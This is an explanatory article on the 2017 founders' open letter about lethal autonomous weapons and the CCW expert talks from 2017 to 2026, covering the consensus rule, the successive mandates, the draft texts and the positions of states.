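# The 2017 founders' letter on lethal autonomous weapons and what the UN talks produced

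## What the letter said, who signed it and what it asked for

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) companies sent an open letter to the governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on weapons of war. The signers included Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The founders asked the governments to protect the world from lethal autonomous weapons, which critics call "killer robots". The treaty's members had agreed eight months earlier to open formal talks on such weapons, but the talks have not led to a binding ban.

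### The weapons, the treaty and the talks

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), an earlier appeal by AI researchers, gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit certain criteria. It excludes drones whose pilots choose every target from a distance.

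Weapons with some autonomy have existed for decades. *What are LAWS?*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), says that the most common examples are defensive, such as missile defences and sentry systems, and that a weapon does not need AI to be autonomous. States have never agreed on one definition. The closest they have come is provisional wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from the expert talks. That wording describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

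The CCW opened for signature in 1981. Its main text sets out how the treaty works, and five attached protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. UNODA explains that any High Contracting Party, meaning any state that has joined, may propose a further protocol on another kind of weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons could take that form. Campaigners often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states adopted it before anyone had used such a weapon. The treaty had 123 parties in December 2016 and 128 by March 2025.

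These states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) describes how Russia and Cuba blocked a widely supported Irish proposal merely to hold informal consultations on incendiary weapons. A state can also let through a proposal it dislikes. In December 2016, Russia spoke against formal talks on autonomous weapons but did not block them.

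The Fifth Review Conference, one of the meetings that CCW members hold about every five years, created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 had led up to this decision. In practice, the GGE is a meeting of states, open to every CCW party and attended by outside organisations. The CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) scheduled it to meet for ten days in 2017, chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The CCW's *Final report* (2017) made explicit that the group must work, and adopt its own reports, by consensus.

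On 30 May 2017 Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador due to preside over that year's meeting of the parties, announced that the first five of those ten days, planned for 21 to 25 August, were cancelled for lack of funds. Members pay for CCW meetings through assessed contributions, and UN accounting rules required the money 90 days in advance. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty ban, put most of the blame on Brazil in *Diplomatic Efforts Falter*. Brazil had last paid its CCW dues in 2010 and accounted for 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties. Rowland still meant to hold the November session if the money arrived, according to the Arms Control Association's *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (2017).

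States had already created the GGE and then failed to fund it when the founders wrote to it, so the founders had no part in its creation.

### Three paragraphs to the states

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney and a key organiser of the letter, released it in Melbourne on 21 August, at the opening of a large AI conference. The GGE was due to meet for the first time that day, but did not. The letter has three paragraphs and is still online as the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017).

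The signatories open the letter by saying that, as companies whose technologies others might turn into weapons, they feel "especially responsible" for raising the alarm. They welcome the creation of the GGE and say that many of their researchers and engineers are "eager to offer technical advice".

The founders praise the choice of Gill as chair and ask the High Contracting Parties to "work hard at finding means" to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse, and avoid their destabilising effects. They regret the cancelled meeting and urge states to double their efforts in November.

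Newspapers quoted the letter's last paragraph. The founders write that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare". The researchers of 2015 had used the same phrase, naming gunpowder and nuclear arms as the first two revolutions. The founders expect the weapons to allow armed conflict on a larger scale than ever and faster than people can follow. Despots and terrorists could use them against innocent populations, and hackers could make them behave in undesirable ways. "We do not have long to act," the founders write, and they implore states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

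The signatories offer only technical advice in return. They make no promise about what their own companies will build or sell, which is relevant to Musk's later military work.

### The missing word

The letter does not contain the words "ban", "treaty" or "prohibit", but the press release from Walsh's university, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), says in both its headline and its first sentence that the companies are urging the UN to ban the weapons. *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own launch-day post, describes the letter in the same way.

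At least one reporter noticed the difference that day. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, wrote for *Fortune* that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release, although the magazine's headline followed the release. *Killer Robots Drive Concern but Odds of Ban Less Clear*, published in The Cipher Brief a week later, included the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that the nuance was "clearly intentional". It also concluded that the signatories probably did not agree on a remedy.

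This is plausible, but it rests on the wording alone. The signatories who spoke in public leaned towards a ban. In the press release, Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics, the first signatory, called for an international ban, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called for a treaty. When IEEE Spectrum asked Walsh what the closing plea meant in practice, he said an international ban like those on chemical and biological weapons was "likely the best way" (*Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Perhaps the organisers wanted a ban and wrote a text that less committed founders could also sign, but no public statement by the drafters settles the question.

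Because the press release and the letter differ, the letter can be judged by two standards. By the press release's standard, success means a ban, and there is none. The letter itself asked for effort and results but left the method to states. Its request for effort was modest, asking them to hold the November meeting and work harder at it. Its request for results was in one respect more demanding than a ban, since a treaty that the main military powers stayed out of would satisfy the press release but still fail to prevent an arms race.

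### Who signed and who did not

The 116 signatories came from 26 countries and, by Conn's count, nearly 100 companies, since some firms had several founders on the list. Besides Musk and Suleyman, the press release highlighted Esben Østergaard of the Danish firm Universal Robots and Jerome Monceaux, a founder of the French firm behind the Nao and Pepper robots. It also highlighted Jürgen Schmidhuber and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. It did not highlight Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, but he appears next to Suleyman on the published list, and Conn's post named both. Geoffrey Hinton, another deep-learning pioneer, signed as the founder of a small company, DNNresearch.

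Most of the other signatories came from small firms that made service robots, drones, machine-vision software and chatbots. One firm, Cafe X Technologies, sold coffee made by robots. Founders from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed, including those of the Chinese robot maker UBTECH and the Russian firm Promobot, and a sizeable group came from India. No one from Israel or South Korea signed, although the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted both among the states already using weapons with some autonomy.

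No one from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM or Microsoft signed, and Google appears on the list only through DeepMind, which it owned. Boston Dynamics, known for its walking robots, and the big arms manufacturers are also absent. These include Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems, which Morris named as firms that already had autonomous weapons or their precursors on sale or in development. The closest thing to a defence company on the list is probably ARISEM, a French firm that the arms group Thales had bought, whose founder signed. The letter is therefore good evidence of concern among people who built robots and AI for civilian markets, but little evidence of what the companies that would sell such weapons to armies thought.

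### From researchers to industry

Walsh had also helped organise the 2015 letter, which came from researchers, and had released it at the same conference series. By the launch of the founders' letter, the 2015 letter had more than 20,000 signatures, about 3,100 of them from people working in AI and robotics. Hassabis had also signed it.

The researchers' earlier letter was more specific than the founders' letter. It called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or rare materials. If one major power pressed ahead, others would follow, the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and sooner or later they would reach the black market. The researchers compared themselves to chemists and biologists who had backed the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and they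 feared that military uses would turn the public against AI in general. The founders' letter kept the warnings about an arms race and a third revolution in warfare, but dropped the call for a ban and any attempt to define the weapons.

Walsh gave IEEE Spectrum two reasons for writing again after two years: to show that the industry putting AI into people's lives shared the researchers' concern, and to add impetus to talks that had stalled for want of "a few hundred thousand dollars". According to the press release, Clearpath Robotics was the only company that had formally called for a ban until then. Among the diplomats, Gill favoured action at the international, national and industry levels together, which Human Rights Watch (2017) noted with approval in a statement to the November meeting. Companies also stood to lose business if states regulated too broadly, so their request for action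 was harder to dismiss as the worry of outsiders, though this doesn't show how much it influenced governments.

### The objections of 2017

Critics doubted that anyone could say what a ban would cover. Paul Scharre, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the difficulty in *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (World Economic Forum, 2017). Weapons had been gradually automated over 70 years, beginning with torpedoes and missiles that home in on a target after launch. More than 30 nations already had defensive weapons that, once switched on, could find and attack incoming threats by themselves while a person watched and could step in. A ban on all weapons that select and engage their own targets would cover these defensive weapons too.

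Campaigners answered that a ban could leave such systems out. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that the debate was mainly about future mobile weapons, and that states could exempt defences aimed only at incoming munitions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took the same position, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. This exemption deals with missile shields but leaves harder cases unresolved. Scharre described stealth drones that would fly deep into enemy territory with little or no radio contact. Their owners might restrict them to fixed targets that a person had approved, much like cruise missiles, or might let them hunt for new ones, so whether a ban covered a drone could depend on how it was used.

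IEEE Spectrum reported the common criticism that a ban would be practically impossible to implement, because civilian and military technology overlap heavily and a weapon with a human in charge can differ very little from one without. Gariepy, the letter's first signatory, largely agreed. Speaking personally, Gariepy had not found any feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is easy for an outsider to check. Gariepy proposed auditable fail-safes so that investigators could trace an attack to the person who authorised it, and thought that a shared understanding that war should not work this way could restrain governments even without a ban.

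Others expected some states to violate a ban. The commentary in The Cipher Brief pointed out that Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad had used chemical weapons despite the widespread horror at them, and argued that a ban might constrain only law-abiding states. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017), published two days after the launch, replied that none of the doubters was making a serious case for unchecked development. That was fair, but it supports doing something without answering the doubters' question of whether a ban would work.

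The remaining objection was that autonomy might save lives. Scharre wrote for the World Economic Forum that future machines might choose targets better than soldiers do and so spare civilians, much as self-driving cars might reduce road deaths. Walsh replied that he was more concerned about the machines of the day. "I worry more about stupid AI than smart AI," he told IEEE Spectrum, meaning systems that could not comply with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The researchers had answered differently in 2015, arguing that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians without new tools for killing people, and that replacing soldiers with machines would make it easier to go to war.

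Walsh's reply weakens as the technology improves. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had a reply that does not depend on how accurate the weapons are, because it objected to letting a machine take a human life at all. Scharre, who did not endorse a ban, thought the question to ask was which of these decisions people should still keep for themselves if machines could one day make them all.

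## How the consensus rule shaped the expert talks, 2017 to 2023

The founders had asked governments to double their efforts in November 2017, when the GGE held its first session. By the end of 2023, its members had agreed on eleven principles and a series of mandates, but had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. The consensus rule let a few states keep a commitment to negotiate one out of every text.

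### From working paper to mandate

A proposal begins as a working paper, which a state can file without other states' consent. In 2022 Argentina and ten other states filed a "Draft Protocol VI", which would have been the CCW's sixth protocol. The United States and five allies filed a paper on principles and good practices instead.

Delegations debate the papers, and the chair drafts a report. This is the first stage at which a single delegation can block a proposal, by holding out until the others delete a sentence. In July 2022 the delegations discussed the proposals for two days and then worked on the draft until the end of the week. The final text, the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), lists legally binding instruments as one option among several, alongside "the option that no further legal measures are needed".

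The report then goes to the parties, who meet once a year and set the GGE's next mandate. A state can still block at that meeting what it accepted in the GGE. In November 2022 the parties adopted the mandate the GGE had recommended, to "intensify the consideration of proposals". Argentina's group had to try again, and in 2023 it filed a draft protocol with three more co-sponsors. Even with a mandate to negotiate, adopting the finished protocol would have required another consensus among the parties.

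Objections can also delay a meeting's work before it starts. The CCW recorded that in 2017 the parties could not agree on a revised agenda for their annual meeting. In November 2023 they could not confirm their rules of procedure, and the CCW counted only two plenary meetings in three days. When the GGE fails to agree, the chair can still publish a personal summary, which does not commit any of the parties. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) lists points that needed more clarification "to be ready for consensus".

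### Eleven principles

Eighty-six countries took part in the first session, according to Teicher's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (2025). They agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, as Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* reported. The parties then gave the GGE ten more days in 2018, with the same broad task of exploring options that they had set in 2016. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, write in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* that the parties had kept the task vague on purpose, because three years of informal talks had left them disagreeing widely about what the problem was.

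In April 2018 Austria and other states proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). Other delegations suggested a non-binding political declaration of principles. The GGE rejected both ideas that August and kept its existing mandate, after eight hours of overtime that ended at 1:10 on a Saturday morning, according to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that attended.

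The same session did produce ten "possible guiding principles", which the delegations set out in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). In 2019 the GGE dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the parties adopted the full list that November. Three of them give the flavour:

- International humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones.
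- Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".
- The interaction between people and machines, which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful. (This is the addition of 2019.)

None of the eleven principles prohibits a weapon, sets a minimum of human control or requires a person to approve a target. A state could accept them all and still field a weapon that chooses its own targets, as long as it judged the weapon lawful and kept someone answerable for it. Under one principle, states should even consider how the technology might help them comply with the law. The delegations also affirmed the list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so it left the question of a treaty open. The disarmament group Article 36 (2019) pointed out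 that France and Germany nevertheless later presented the list as "a political declaration".

At the 2019 session, most states spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement", arguing that people could read "control" in contradictory ways. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the GGE removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its report at American insistence, although earlier reports had used it. Russia argued that autonomy was not a key characteristic of these weapons, since many existing weapons already had it. Russia also objected to the idea that future work might lead to a "normative and operational framework", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, a commentary from a disarmament programme that follows the talks. The framework did enter the mandate for 2020 and 2021, but no state had to accept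 that it meant a treaty.

### The mandate of December 2021

The pandemic prevented a report in 2020, which left the GGE only 2021 to prepare for the Sixth Review Conference. On the final day of the group's last meeting before the conference, delegations stripped the substance from the draft and sent the conference no recommendation for a mandate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blamed a small group of states that included the United States, Britain, India and Russia.

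The Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December, therefore had to word the mandate itself. It told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and other options. A discussion group can "consider" and "elaborate" indefinitely, and "possible measures" could mean anything from a treaty to a list of good practices. The mandate mentioned the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, but only as an example for the group to take into account.

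Acheson (2021), who followed the conference for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, reports in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that nearly every delegation that spoke on the draft regretted its lack of ambition. Austria said the logic of "something being better than nothing" was unconvincing on such an urgent matter. Palestine warned that delay favoured weapons developers by giving them time to work before any rules existed. The American delegation answered that disappointment was not failure, and that multilateralism meant recognising differences and continuing to work.

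Austria had a veto too, but it gave Austria less leverage. Austria could have ended the GGE's work by blocking the weak mandate, but it could not have obtained a stronger one. Although every state has the same formal power, the consensus rule favours states content with no new rules, because they lose little when the talks collapse.

### The report and the mandate of 2023

The clearest record of how objections changed a text comes from May 2023. The chair, Ambassador Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, circulated a draft titled *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (United Nations, 2023). Two weeks later, states adopted a version that also appeared in French as *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (United Nations, 2023). The draft and the adopted version differ on nearly every point that would have mattered for a treaty.

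| Subject | Chair's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons the rules cover | Weapons that, after activation, can find, choose and attack targets without a person stepping in | No definition |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if the user cannot anticipate and control the effects as the law requires | No use if the weapon is incapable of lawful use |
| Predictability | Measures to make systems predictable, understandable and traceable | No such requirement |
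| Limits on targets, duration and area | Part of the measures that development and deployment "must include", where appropriate | States "should" set them where necessary |
| Next mandate | Develop "a single set of measures" | Left to the parties in November |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, concluded that the adopted prohibition "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". It explained in *Autonomous weapons* (2023) that the wording gives no guidance on which weapons could not be used lawfully. The ICRC wanted states to prohibit weapons that target people directly and weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict.

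A group of 52 states had supported the draft, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). The chair then moved the negotiations into informal meetings, and on the last evening he ruled, at Russia's request, that the campaigners and the ICRC must leave the room. States finished at about one in the morning. The campaign blames the cuts on militarised states that are investing in such weapons. Comparing the two texts confirms the cuts, but outsiders cannot tell which government asked for which deletion because the talks were private.

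Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) argues that Russia, China, India and the United States let some things through because a complete failure would have made other states more likely to start a treaty process elsewhere. If so, the threat of negotiating outside the CCW was a weak check on the veto.

In November the parties agreed on a new mandate, again in talks closed to civil society. The GGE was now to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". It was to report to the next Review Conference and preferably finish before the end of 2025. This was an advance on the 2021 mandate, whose "possible measures" need not lead to an instrument at all. But an instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, and the clause about its nature kept both open. "Elements" are also only parts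 of a text that might be negotiated later. Supporters of a treaty could therefore say that they had begun to write it, even though the mandate did not oblige opponents to conclude one.

### The case against binding rules and the case for them

Some opponents of a treaty argued that existing law was enough, because international humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whatever technology a state uses. In 2023 the United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, set out this position in draft articles that the United Nations (2023) circulated. The six governments proposed prohibitions, for example on designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, but derived them from law that already bound them.

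Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, called the argument circular. According to Acheson, the same governments held that current law was sufficient and that it contained no inherent ban on autonomous weapons, since it did not mention them. Austria had raised a more practical objection in 2019, that each state reviews the legality of new weapons at its own discretion, so these national reviews do not create a common standard. An international panel of scientists added that weapons with machine learning are hard to review this way.

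Russia and the United States also argued that autonomy could improve compliance with the law by letting armed forces apply force more precisely. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought it would weaken compliance. Brazil feared that accountability would lose its meaning if people no longer had to answer for their own choices. Austria, Brazil and Mexico also made a moral argument that a human being should directly make the decision to use force.

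The claim about precision is a serious argument against a total ban. It has less weight against the two-tier approach, which many states favoured by 2023. That approach calls for a treaty that would prohibit weapons nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest, so a weapon that spared civilians could remain legal.

Countries also disagreed about definitions. In 2018 Russia wanted the GGE to discuss future systems with advanced AI and leave out existing highly automated weapons. In 2019 India suggested that an autonomous weapon might be defined by its ability to learn by itself or redefine its own mission. Costa Rica and Peru found this too narrow. A treaty based on either idea could have left most weapons then in service unregulated. That may be partly why Russia and India proposed them, though neither government said so.

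### Lasers, landmines and the limits of the explanation

Campaigners often blame the deadlock on the consensus rule, which Acheson describes as an "absolute veto for every single delegation", and there is good evidence for this view. By the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' count, more than 90 states wanted to negotiate a binding instrument by May 2023. Under majority voting, they would probably have got a mandate to do so.

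But CCW members once banned blinding lasers under the same rule. In 2020, Elvira Rosert of the University of Hamburg and Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines.

Sweden and Switzerland began to press for a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, at which doctors, lawyers and engineers explained what the weapons would do to soldiers' eyes. The ICRC worked mainly by persuading governments in private. The United States first opposed a ban, then became one of its leading supporters and adopted its own policy of not using the weapons. It also got the narrower text it wanted, which covered lasers designed to blind permanently and left out accidental injuries. The parties adopted the protocol in October 1995.

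At the same Review Conference, states agreed only to restrict landmines, so governments that wanted a ban pursued one outside the CCW. Canada opened a separate process in 1996, in which states could decide by a two-thirds majority and only supporters of a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part and tried to weaken the text. States signed the treaty in December 1997, after 14 months of negotiations. It has almost ended the use and production of these mines, although several major powers never joined.

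Consensus, then, did not stop a ban when the main military power had changed its mind or when enough states were ready to act without the powers that objected. Neither condition held for autonomous weapons. Article 36 attributed the CCW's inability to act to "international military politics", meaning that some CCW members were investing heavily in the same technology. The consensus rule let those members weaken the texts, but a majority vote would not have made them join a treaty.

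The states that wanted a treaty were also not ready to leave the talks. Rosert and Sauer counted only 30 states in favour of a ban in 2020. Few of them were influential, and no government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines. By 2023, 90 states supported negotiations, but the two figures are hard to compare because a state can support negotiations without supporting a ban. Still, 90 is well above the third of all states that scholars sometimes treat as the tipping point for a new norm. The theory also requires support from influential states, which was still missing.

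Rosert and Sauer think the weapons themselves are another obstacle. Mines and lasers are recognisable categories of weapon, and campaigners could show the limbs lost to mines or describe the blindness caused by lasers. Autonomy, they argue, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often without changing how it looks, and it leaves no characteristic wound. This makes it hard to separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones, or to turn the public against one kind of object. Complaints about the machines' mistakes, like Walsh's about "stupid AI", may not last either.

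Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to argue mainly from human dignity and to ask for a positive legal duty to keep weapons under human control. They thought it too early to leave the CCW and suggested that campaigners instead contest its consensus rule and press for majority voting, since consensus is a tradition that the convention does not strictly require.

The talks moved partly in the recommended direction on control. States agreed in the 2023 report that they needed to retain control over these weapons in order to obey the law, but the wording did not require a person to exercise that control or specify how much was enough. By 2025 the GGE's chair was circulating a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). A duty of control avoids the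 problem of defining a category of weapons, but opponents could dilute it just as they had diluted a prohibition. The argument from dignity had less influence. The delegations named ethical perspectives as a guide for their work, but the ICRC found little trace of them in the prohibition.

The parties have not tried majority voting. A state that expects to lose votes has good reason to resist it, and states that could not confirm their existing rules in November 2023 were unlikely to agree on new ones. They twice specified in the mandate they adopted that week that the GGE was to proceed by consensus. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the nature of the instrument still undecided (United Nations, 2026).

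## The draft rules of 2024 to 2026 and the decision to leave their legal force open

The 2023 mandate required the GGE to formulate "elements of an instrument" but did not specify the kind of instrument. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, put forward a working draft that delegations called the rolling text because he kept revising it. States spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over the three years. In September 2026 they agreed on a final report based on the draft, and in November they decided to develop it into an instrument but left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

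### Five parts and two tiers

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 has five parts. The first describes the weapons. The second restates general rules of law, including the rule that obligations fall on states and people, not machines. The third contains the prohibitions and the main conditions of use. The fourth lists precautions over a weapon's lifetime, such as legal reviews, realistic testing, and measures against biased data and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The fifth deals with responsibility, including the investigation of incidents.

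The third part follows the two-tier approach. Its first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits use where the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. States would have to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, though they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

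The second tier permits other autonomous weapons under conditions. States should limit a weapon's types of target, its duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for instance through machine learning during an operation. Most of these conditions use the word "should", while the prohibitions use "prohibited" or "shall", so much of the second tier might be only advice even in a binding protocol.

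States argued at length about how to describe the weapons. A narrow reading of "lethal" could exempt a drone built to destroy radars or vehicles, even if people were likely to be inside them. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair had removed a definition of the word by January 2026. The December draft says instead that a weapon still counts if someone can use it without killing anyone.

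The chair also put "identify" back beside "select" and "engage". Because "and" joins the three verbs, a weapon must perform all three tasks without an operator to fall under the description. If a person or a separate computer system identified the possible targets and the weapon only chose among them, its owner could argue that the rules did not apply.

The dispute over human control was partly about what existing law already requires. The December draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the weapons' use lawful. Governments that wanted a treaty argued that existing law places duties on people but leaves a gap when a machine makes the choices. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods, according to an automatic transcript in the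 United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Both sides could agree to the phrase "is needed" because it does not specify whether the need comes from existing law or from a new rule.

In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (October 2025), Liu named the definition of these weapons and human control over them as the main disagreements. Liu thought that the GGE might well fail to agree on the outstanding issues, and that even if it succeeded, treaty negotiations might not start until after 2026. The GGE did agree, but treaty negotiations had not started by the end of 2026.

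### What the September report kept and removed

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, the last day of its final session. According to Human Rights Watch, the meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on the changes.

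The comparison below relies on two sources for the final report. One is Human Rights Watch, and the other is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article in which the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 goes through the official documents.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapons | Identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | The same three tasks, with the capacity to cause death; leaves out attacks in which people fix the specific target and the timing |
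| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate | Use prohibited | No ban on unpredictable weapons, according to the ICRC |
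| Limits on targets, duration and area | States should set them | Kept, where appropriate |
| Deactivation | States should ensure it is possible in time | Kept, as far as feasible |
| Bias in data and automation bias | States should take measures against both | Kept |
| Responsibility | People and states cannot transfer it to machines | Kept |

Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft contains none of these words, so delegations must have cut them from another version, probably a later one. States had struck similar requirements from the 2023 report.

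The ban on unpredictable weapons has a similar history. States removed it from the chair's draft in 2023, and a version returned in the December 2025 draft. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC told the Review Conference that the ban had broad support but did not reach the final text. The ICRC judged that the GGE had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions, and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

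The removal of design and development may matter as much. Engineers decide early how much information a weapon will provide about its choices and how well it will respond to a late command to stop, and a commander can do little to change this in the field. National legal reviews might still catch a bad design, but each state conducts its own.

The report contained an agreed description of the weapons, which earlier reports had lacked. Delegations then asked what the new exception meant when people chose a "specific group of targets" instead of a single one. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch answered that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example a particular formation. If they only named a category and the weapon selected targets within it, the weapon would still count as autonomous. The exception would therefore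 cover an order to attack one column of tanks that an officer had found, but not an order to attack any tank in a valley.

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference endorsed them but had much more difficulty agreeing on how to continue the work.

### The positions before the Review Conference

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It thought autonomous weapons had great advantages, including for compliance with humanitarian law. It said the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions" and called discussion in any other forum counterproductive.

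The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding instrument would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians.

European states were divided, though many wanted a treaty. On 22 October a group of 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting. Britain did not join. It had told the September meeting that the next mandate should preserve the consensus reached there, while Austria had said that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing.

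Peru's ambassador was to chair the committee responsible for autonomous weapons at the Review Conference. The ambassador promised to work impartially, but described the committee's work as contributing to the "progressive development" of the law of armed conflict, a phrase that allows for new rules. China also spoke in favour of developing rules within the CCW, provided all parties could accept the mandate.

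By the time the conference opened, several timetables were competing. The 日本時事新聞 article sets them beside the outcome:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
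| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They worked on the mandate in closed meetings, so the fullest account of the drafting is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules.

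According to this account, a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Delegations also disagreed about the content, extending their earlier dispute about human control to the whole treaty. One heavily qualified sentence suggested that the text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

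On Friday afternoon a new text proposed negotiating a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. The majority then made a series of concessions, and the framework protocol became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

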